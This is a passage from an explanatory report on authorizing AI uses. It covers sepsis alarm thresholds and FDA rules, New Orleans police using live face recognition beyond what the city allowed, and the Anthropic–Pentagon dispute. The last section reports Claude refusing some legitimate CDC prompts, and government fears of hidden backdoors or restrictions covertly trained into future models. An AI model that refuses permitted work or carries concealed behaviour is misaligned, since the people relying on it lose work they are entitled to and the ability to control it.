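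In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The configuration had not changed, but it no longer suited the patients. Michigan was able to respond because nurses reported the problem and someone had the authority to switch the alerts off.

Hospitals can also get different results from the same threshold in ordinary times. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments at a threshold of 6. Sensitivity was 14.7 percent and specificity was 95.3 percent. At those rates, among 1,000 patients with Michigan's sepsis rate, the model would catch 10 cases, miss 60 and raise 44 false alarms. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the correct alarms gave no advance notice.

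### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, which Epic can retrain on a hospital's own past patients. It also addresses a flaw in the first version. That version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the first version's AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment.

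The largest independent test of the new version is by Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covers 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one:

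| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% | Patients without sepsis who set off an alarm | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |

A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. Epic's suggested starting point of 25 would also have been too high for Michigan to reach 60 percent, and lower than the other three hospitals needed to reach it.

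Even the 60 percent figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, who made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour because they are unreliable until a blood count comes back. If those patients are counted as missed, a threshold of 14 would catch about 42 percent of Michigan's cases.

Dutta and colleagues' study shows what a hospital gains and loses by moving the threshold. They ran the new version at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals without showing the scores to clinicians, and 2.9 percent of 198,494 visits involved sepsis. A threshold of 9 gave the best statistical balance, with a sensitivity of 82 percent. They also report that 20 percent of alarms were correct at a threshold that catches 60 percent of cases. For 10,000 patients, the two settings compare as follows:

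| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, catching 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 242 | 176 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 52 | 118 |
| False alarms | about 1,870 | about 700 |

Choosing the higher threshold spares staff about 18 false alarms for each additional case the model misses. No formula can determine whether that is a good exchange. A missed alarm does not always mean missed sepsis, since clinicians often recognize the condition themselves, and a false alarm can lead to anything from a glance at a chart to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. A hospital knows its staffing and patients better than Epic does, so there is good reason to let it choose. But it can choose sensibly only if it has tested the model on its own patients, and Wong and colleagues (2026) write that health systems commonly skip this step.

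Muting repeated alerts, which Wong and colleagues recommend in the same paper to reduce the burden on staff, can also worsen the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues tested the new version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. When they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the ratio rose to 24 to one. Muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later, useful one. The study covered only one regional system, and retraining might have improved the results, but the findings suggest that hospitals should test the muting rule together with the threshold.

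By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the first. As with the infusion pumps' drug libraries, improvements reach many patients only long after release. None of these studies was designed to measure whether the new version saves lives, so that is not yet known.

### Why some decision support escapes FDA review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Whether a product counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, which the FDA infers from the company's labeling, advertising and other statements. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exemption. The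 software must:

- not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines
- offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing the professional's judgment
- let the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. The reasoning is that a doctor who can check the advice will catch its errors.

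Sepsis alarms have difficulty meeting the last condition. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would still regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A model that warns of sepsis a few hours ahead looks much more like the second kind. CITI Program, a research-training organization, also reads the 2026 guidance as still treating time-critical alarms, such as those for sepsis, as device functions.

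The FDA's 2022 guidance had placed the limit on time-critical software under the third condition instead, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the 2022 version added conditions that were not in the law and held back useful software. The revision relaxed some points but probably makes little difference for sepsis alarms.

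Such guidance is not binding, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first version without FDA clearance. For those hospitals, the "approved" description of the system was whatever their own committees had decided.

### What clearance covers

Other sepsis tools have gone through FDA review, including one from Bayesian Health that the agency cleared in April 2026. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the review documents. The tool shows a single flag, "Sepsis Risk High", instead of a score. In a study of 7,732 visits at four hospitals, it flagged 79.4 percent of sepsis cases around the time of onset and did not flag 89.5 percent of patients without sepsis. About 12 percent of its flags were correct. The study did not meet the company's goal of showing with 95 percent confidence that the tool caught more than 80 percent of cases, but the FDA cleared the tool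 based on the evidence as a whole.

The studies used different patients and different definitions of sepsis, so these figures do not show that the cleared tool is more accurate than Epic's. Review helps hospitals by showing them how the product performed at the setting the regulator examined. The documents also describe gaps in the evidence. For example, Bayesian Health had not validated its tool in maternity patients or in people who had surgery in the past 90 minutes.

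US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for purposes outside its labeling, called off-label use, but generally bars the manufacturer from promoting those uses. Sepsis ImmunoScore, an earlier tool the FDA authorized, is intended for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. If a hospital ran it on everyone in the emergency department, a smaller share of the patients scored would have sepsis, so a larger share of the warnings would probably be false. The freedom to use devices off-label suits a doctor deciding for one patient better than a hospital choosing a setting once for thousands.

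Manufacturers also need to update learned models, and since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan could suit a product like Epic's second version, which becomes a slightly different model at each hospital that retrains it. The plan could allow retraining and a range of thresholds, provided each site first runs a silent test like Mass General Brigham's. But the plan binds the manufacturer, so it would limit a hospital's choice of threshold only if the software enforced the range.

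*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoping review which found that only 9.0 percent of documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective post-market surveillance study. Some companies may monitor their products without mentioning it in these documents. Bayesian Health's summary describes a plan to track the tool's performance and tell users about it, but a plan doesn't count as a study. Konrad and colleagues argue that authorization should attach to a specific use rather than to a model in general, because a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. The four health systems' results support this argument, since even the same use needed a different threshold at each site.

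### What vendors must disclose

In 2021, Wong and colleagues complained that vendors described their models' performance in confidential documents that no independent expert had reviewed. Epic answered that customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. Both statements can be true, because hospital administrators can read documents that outside researchers cannot.

In December 2023, the federal office that certifies health-record software finalized a rule requiring vendors of certified software to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. The requirement took effect in January 2025. The facts include the tool's intended use, the uses its developer warns against, its training data and its measured performance. Vendors may mark some items, including external validation, as unavailable. In December 2025, the office proposed removing these requirements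 as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden on developers.

Without the rule, a hospital would depend on its contract and the vendor's goodwill for this information. Epic says it already provides much of it, so repeal might matter more for customers of vendors that disclose less. Even with full disclosure, a hospital would still have to work out its own threshold. Michigan had to run the model on its own patients and count the results to learn that a score of 14 catches 60 percent of its measurable cases, which is a simple form of deployment audit.

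## Live face recognition in New Orleans: a mode the city had not allowed

The main dispute over face recognition in New Orleans was about a live mode that the city had not approved. The city let its police search for a match to a face in a photograph after a violent crime. For about two years, some officers also received automatic phone alerts from street cameras that checked passing faces against a list of wanted people. The police left this mode out of the reports they owed the city council.

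### Searching a photograph and scanning a street

In a retrospective search, an investigator tries to identify an unknown person from a picture, perhaps from a shop's security camera. Software reduces the face to a set of measurements, compares them with a database of mugshots or other photographs, and returns the closest matches for a person to examine. In live recognition, police try to locate people on a watchlist. An operator loads the list, and the software checks every face that passes a camera and sends an alert with the location whenever one resembles somebody on it.

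Photo searches can do serious harm. In *One Year of New Orleans Police Department Facial Recognition Data*, Thompson describes how Randal Reid, a Georgia man, spent six days in jail after face recognition wrongly linked him to a theft in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. But a photo search starts from one unknown face and leaves investigators time to check the result. A live system scans everyone on the street, and officers may have only minutes to check an alert before the person walks away.

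The number of faces also affects the number of errors. If a system compares *N* faces with a list of *W* people, and *f* is the chance that any two different people match, then:

expected false matches = *N* × *W* × *f*

Suppose *f* is one in 10 million and 50,000 people pass the cameras in a day. Project NOLA, the nonprofit that runs the cameras, had about 250 people on its "hot lists" in December 2025, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). In 2023, Project NOLA wrote that its whole database held more than 30,000.

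| | Faces | People on the list | Comparisons | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo search | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.003 |
| One day of live scanning, short list | 50,000 | 250 | 12.5 million | 1.25 |
| One day of live scanning, whole database | 50,000 | 30,000 | 1.5 billion | 150 |

If the cameras also correctly spot four wanted people a day, about one alert in four is false with the short list.

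In real systems, investigators often start from a blurred picture, which makes a photo search less accurate than this, and live cameras record the same person repeatedly. In *Face value*, a television report, Schirm (2025) walked around the French Quarter with Project NOLA's founder, Bryan Lagarde, who had put himself on the watchlist. The cameras flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes. That shows the system can find someone on its watchlist, but not how often it flags someone else. A stranger who resembled a wanted person could set off a similar run of alerts. Lagarde told NPR that there are hundreds of hits on busy days. A handful of people could produce that many, and nobody has published how many are wrong.

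### Amazon's 80 percent default

The value of *f* depends partly on the match threshold, as a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition software showed in 2018. Amazon sold Rekognition to some police departments, and by default it reported a match at a similarity score of 80 percent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used that default to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members.

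Amazon replied that it advised police to use a threshold of 99 percent. It said it had run a similar test at that setting, with a much larger set of faces, and found no false matches. Both results can be right. The ACLU's test made about 13.4 million comparisons and produced roughly one false match per 480,000. At that rate, the short watchlist in the example above would produce about 26 false alerts a day. Raising the threshold to 99 percent would reduce false alerts but, as with the sepsis alarms, increase misses.

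Customers did not have to follow Amazon's advice. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition said in 2019 that it set no threshold. That is defensible for a photo search, where an investigator looks through the few closest results, but a live system needs a threshold to decide when to send an alert. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face recognition in 2020.

### What the 2022 ordinance allowed

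New Orleans had already discovered one unapproved use of face recognition by its police. The city council banned the technology in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens reported that police had been using it through state and federal agencies despite years of denials. Shaun Ferguson, then the police superintendent, said he had "no idea" his department had access (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*, 2020).

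The council lifted the ban in July 2022, after a rise in homicides, and added restrictions in August. A draft of the restrictions required a judge or magistrate to approve each request. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, and the council removed the requirement, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

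The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) sets out the procedure that remained. An officer had to name the crime that justified the search and certify that other reasonable ways to identify the person had failed. A supervisor had to approve each request. The image then went to a state center in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Even then, the match alone did not justify an arrest. The policy forbade using face recognition "as a surveillance tool" and defined surveillance to include observing the movements of identifiable people.

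Police also had to report to the council every quarter how often they requested searches, whom they were searching for, and whether an arrest followed. In the first year they made 19 requests, by Thompson's account. They canceled two, and two more were refused because the crimes were not serious enough. The other 15 produced six matches, three of which officers found to be wrong through other evidence. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) covers most of the same period.

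The reports counted requests, which gave the council a fairly clear picture of photo searches. But a live system sends alerts without anyone filling in a request form, so the council could have read every report without learning that officers were receiving live alerts.

### What the Washington Post found

The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* revealed the live alerts on 19 May 2025. Lagarde, a former police officer, had assembled a network of about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, more than 200 of which could recognize faces. He and his staff controlled the watchlist. When a camera found a possible match, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Officers quickly looked the person up, went to the location and tried to arrest them.

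Project NOLA was the integrator: it combined other companies' cameras and software and decided how to use them. It had no formal contract with the city. Lagarde would not tell the paper who made the equipment, but the officers' app came from Dahua, a Chinese company whose products Congress has barred federal agencies from buying.

The cameras had contributed to dozens of arrests since early 2023, including at least four arrests of people charged only with nonviolent crimes. Most of the detailed police records the paper obtained did not mention face recognition, so defendants might never have known they could challenge a match. None of the cases appeared in the reports to the council. On Facebook, Project NOLA claimed at least 34 arrests, but neither it nor the city kept a public count, so outsiders could not tell how many matches were wrong.

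An investigation could easily move from a photo search to live face recognition. In 2024 a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde still images from a city camera. Lagarde searched old footage by clothing, found a better view of the man's face and used face recognition to get a possible name. The detective confirmed the likeness from photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Up to that point, the police had used only a photo search, although it bypassed the state examiners. Lagarde then added the man to the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras found him in the French Quarter and alerted police. The police report credited Lagarde with helping to identify him but did not mention face recognition or the alert.

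The current superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the app's alerts before the story appeared. On 8 April she told Project NOLA to keep them off until she was sure they complied with the law. She said a captain had raised the problem during a review, but the Washington Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February, and those requests may have prompted the review.

The pause stopped the app's automatic messages to officers, but the cameras kept scanning. Project NOLA's staff still got the alerts and passed locations to police by phone, text and email. In December 2025 Lagarde told NPR that he was still sending the department "unsolicited" tips.

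### Were the alerts only tips?

The police department's spokesman said it did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" the use of Project NOLA's AI by its officers. Kirkpatrick announced a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests followed and how often the matches were wrong. David Barnes, a sergeant in charge of legal research, said officers always had to find probable cause before an arrest and that Lagarde sometimes exaggerated his technology's role. He said the detective in the phone case had asked only for video, not for the man's location.

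Jason Williams, the district attorney, defended the alerts, arguing that a call from Lagarde was no different from one by a neighbor who sees a crime through her window. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, told Schirm that the ordinance allowed police to use face recognition they had not requested and did not control, so "technically, no law was broken."

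Goyeneche's argument has some basis. The 2020 ordinance let the city use evidence from face recognition if no city official had generated it, requested it or known it was being generated. But even if that wording still applied in 2025, it would be a poor defense of the alerts, because officers had installed an app to receive them and detectives had asked Lagarde for help. The alerts also differed from an ordinary neighbor's tip because they relied on 200 cameras and a list of people the police wanted to find.

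Lagarde says Project NOLA is accountable to the people who host its cameras because they can unplug them at any time. That gives a bar owner some control but gives passersby none. He has also described the watchlist in different ways. He told Schirm that the system scanned only for people with felony warrants, but he told NPR that he also tracked people on his own initiative if they seemed to be involved in serious crime.

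The council had approved a photo search with trained examiners, but officers were also using a live system whose list a private citizen controlled. Project NOLA's cameras were working as Lagarde had intended and configured them to, so a check for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong.

### What the city and state did next

In 2025 two council members proposed to legalize live recognition for violent felonies, violations of protective orders, imminent threats and missing people. A supervisor would have had to approve each use, and groups like Project NOLA would have needed a contract with the city. Opponents included the Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) argued that police who had sidestepped modest limits should not get broader powers. The council postponed the vote several times, and the sponsor withdrew the proposal in August. His spokesperson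 said more study was needed, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Critics feared that the state could make the city share a live system with federal immigration agents.

By December the New Orleans Police Department had published a draft policy for comment, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*. It would let officers use face recognition to locate people with arrest warrants, missing people and some others, usually with a lieutenant's written approval. It drops the sentence against using the technology as a surveillance tool. A department policy can't override a city ordinance, so adopting the draft would not by itself make live alerts legal.

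State police and federal agencies were still receiving matches from Project NOLA in late 2025, because the city's ordinance does not apply to them. No court appears to have ruled on whether the alerts to city police violated the ordinance. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR he worried that surveillance by private citizens could get around constitutional limits on the police.

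The network was still operating in August 2026, when *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (Current Affairs) reported that the network's website offered alerts for "blacklisted" people. That month the council required quarterly public reports on police drones, but the rule did not cover face recognition. Bruce Reilly, a civil rights advocate, wrote in *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology* (The Lens, 2026) that nobody had been held accountable for the earlier violations.

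A separate case in 2026 showed the danger of treating a private system's match as an ordinary tip. In *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (The Lens, 2026), a man who had worked for a local youth charity for 16 years wrote that a casino's face recognition had wrongly linked him to a crime and that the casino had passed the information to police. The account is his own and does not explain how the match went wrong.

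### The EU's rule for each live use

Four US states and at least 19 cities explicitly bar their police from live face recognition. The European Union's AI Act, which also divides duties between makers and users of AI, comes closer to mode authorization. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
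- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. The approval limits when and where police may search, and for whom. In an urgent case, police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

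The Act is less strict about searches of recorded images. Police get up to 48 hours to request approval, and they need none for the initial identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. Because the Act regulates the two modes separately, police cannot present live scanning as a kind of photo search. The rule for live use covers police and anyone acting on their behalf, which would probably include a private group that takes requests from detectives. Whether the rule would cover a group that sends tips unasked is less clear, although EU privacy law would restrict such a group in other ways.

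### Is approval case by case too slow?

Police in New Orleans had good reason to complain about delay. A federally mandated audit in 2023 found that investigators thought the state's photo searches took too long and often found nothing. Lagarde says that after the pause, cameras spotted one woman, wanted for sex trafficking, seven times before police arrested her. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports that when ten inmates escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Kirkpatrick said face recognition had helped police identify one of them the same day, and called this "the exact reason" the technology was critical.

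But a judge can approve a live search for a named person for a fixed period, and the cameras can then send alerts immediately, without separate approval for each one. A judge issuing an arrest warrant could consider a live search at the same time. In the phone case, several days passed between the warrant and the alert, so an extra hour for approval would probably have made no difference. The jail escape was more urgent, but a rule like the EU's would have let police start searching before they had approval.

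An emergency exception can become routine, especially if whoever approves its use rarely refuses. The city would need to publish how often police used the exception and how often they received approval afterward. Judges would also need the explanation of the technology that they asked for in 2022. A lieutenant could respond faster than a judge but works for the same department as the officer making the request.

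Requiring approval for each name would also help keep the watchlist short, which would reduce the number of false alerts.

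## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a dispute over who sets the limits

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about whether a developer may forbid a customer to use its product in lawful ways. Anthropic would not let the military use its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Unlike in New Orleans, where police used a system in a way the city had not approved, nobody had shown any misuse by the military when the dispute began. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Claude from its supply chain. By the end of September one court had ruled against the department and another for it.

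Claude is a large language model, which is software trained on enormous amounts of text. It can answer questions and, with access to other programs, carry out tasks. Anthropic is its developer, the department is a deployer, and defense contractors that build Claude into their own products are integrators.

### Claude on classified networks

The parties do not dispute most of the history that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), her final ruling in one of two lawsuits. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200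 million. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Anthropic gave these customers more freedom than it gave the public. Its usage policy for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department raised no security concern about either prohibition while vetting the company and awarding the contract.

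Anthropic describes the uses it forbids as ones "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". That makes the policy partly a statement of intended use, like the list of suitable roads in Tesla's manual.

### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

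Amodei gave a different reason for each prohibition. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written for, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A developer has expertise in how reliable its model is, but no special authority to decide what surveillance law should be. Anthropic's objections were not purely technical, since it also told the court that abandoning the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

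On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. This extended a demand on one company to all the department's AI suppliers.

The government can change what such a clause permits after a company signs it, by changing the law or its own policies. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires senior review of most autonomous weapons, but the department can rewrite it.

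### The ultimatum and the exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no other vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

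Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that needed to phase it out up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. The government later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose this ban.

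On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two statutes. The next day Michael was still negotiating, and wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Contract terms, training and control after delivery

A developer can limit a customer's use of a model by contract, by training the model to refuse, or by keeping the ability to change it or switch it off after delivery. These methods would affect a military operation very differently, but the two sides often treated them as one in their arguments.

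Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company cannot see what the department asks Claude to do, and it has no technical means of enforcing its policy once a model is in service. If the department broke the terms, Anthropic could object, sue or stop supplying new models, but Claude would not stop in the middle of a mission because of the breach.

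The department objected that the terms gave a company a say in military operations. Michael told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. If his account is right, it was a poor arrangement for a commander with minutes to act. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

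The two courts also describe one incident differently. While talking to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) treats this as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Lin notes that the government never explained what the executive's concern was or identified any attempt to stop the operation. Amodei had also told the department, before it excluded Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

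Trained behavior is part of the model, so it is present wherever the model is used. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a document of principles it should act on. A trained refusal can interrupt a task without anyone at Anthropic deciding that it should, and it can also block a legitimate request.

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. This was mainly a configuration problem, because the CDC was using the commercial version, which is set up for the general public, instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix it. Lin's account does not make clear whether Claude's training or a separate filter blocked the prompts, since the commercial version has both. The D.C. Circuit counted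 refusals on "more than one occasion", while Lin describes only this one.

A commander would worry most about Anthropic keeping control of Claude after delivery, because the company could then disable it during a battle. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might do this and that Claude might contain hidden "backdoors". Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such power, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. The company hands a finished model to the department or a contractor and cannot open, alter or shut down that copy. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model. The department and its cloud providers test each new model, and the department decides when to install it.

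The government then changed its argument. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that it told the D.C. Circuit its real fear was that Anthropic would secretly train limits into a future model before delivery and that the department's tests might miss them. Anthropic called the change a "retreat" from a false premise.

The revised argument is harder to dismiss than the original. Testers can try only a small sample of the requests a model will receive, so they could easily miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual combat conditions. But they could miss an accidental refusal in any company's model in the same way. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left its distrust of the company as the remaining argument.

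### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

The dispute went to two courts because Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in California, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on business with the company. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply chain security and applies across federal agencies. A supplier excluded under it must challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

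Lin blocked the government's actions in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts. When Congress passed it, a Senate report described the threat as counterfeit parts and malicious code. Lin reasoned that many suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that Anthropic was not an adversary just because it asked questions and explained publicly why it refused the department's terms, which was all that set it apart from them.

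She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and discuss the alternatives in a notice to Congress. Hegseth stated that no such measures were available, but the government's files contained no sign that anyone had considered any. The obvious alternative was simply to stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department do so, and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

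On the First Amendment, which protects free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Michael's memo said the risk had grown when the company began dealing with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because government lawyers said they feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said, which would mean that Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing.

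Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected the company's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

### The meaning of "manipulate"

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The two statutes look alike, but they differ at the points that decided the case:

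| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do to the product | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on its operation | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |
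| Result for Anthropic | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, under which the company's motives do not matter. Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, gives the judges' definition as "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks.

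The judges also gave the department considerable latitude. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that they asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable. Because national security was at stake, they read ambiguous parts of the statute in the government's favor.

The two prohibitions were contract terms, but the majority linked them to a risk inside the model. It found that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, so the department could reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage".

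This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot enforce its policy technically. Anthropic cannot impose a limit on a copy it has already delivered, but it could train its next model to refuse. It is uncertain how well that would work. A request to identify vehicles in a photograph may not indicate whether a person or a weapon will act on the answer. A model trained to refuse to take part in autonomous warfare could therefore miss some forbidden uses. It could also block permitted ones, which a commander would have good reason to fear.

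On Anthropic's other arguments, National Law Review reports that the majority accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The judges doubted that the designation harmed the company's reputation more than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. They also held that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic's side afterward. They considered the notice prompt, although Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

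Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate", which ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, should cover only hostile or deceptive acts of the same kind. Courts often read lists this way. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor whose lawful restrictions the secretary dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

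Both readings have support in the text. Congress had used "adversary" and "subvert" in the older statute and chose broader words in 2018, which suggests it meant something broader. But if "manipulate" covers every design choice that affects what a product does, it is hard to see why Congress also listed sabotage and malicious functions. Under the majority's reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, or that sends out updates, might qualify as a supply chain risk. The court did not decide such cases. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

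### How far the two rulings agree

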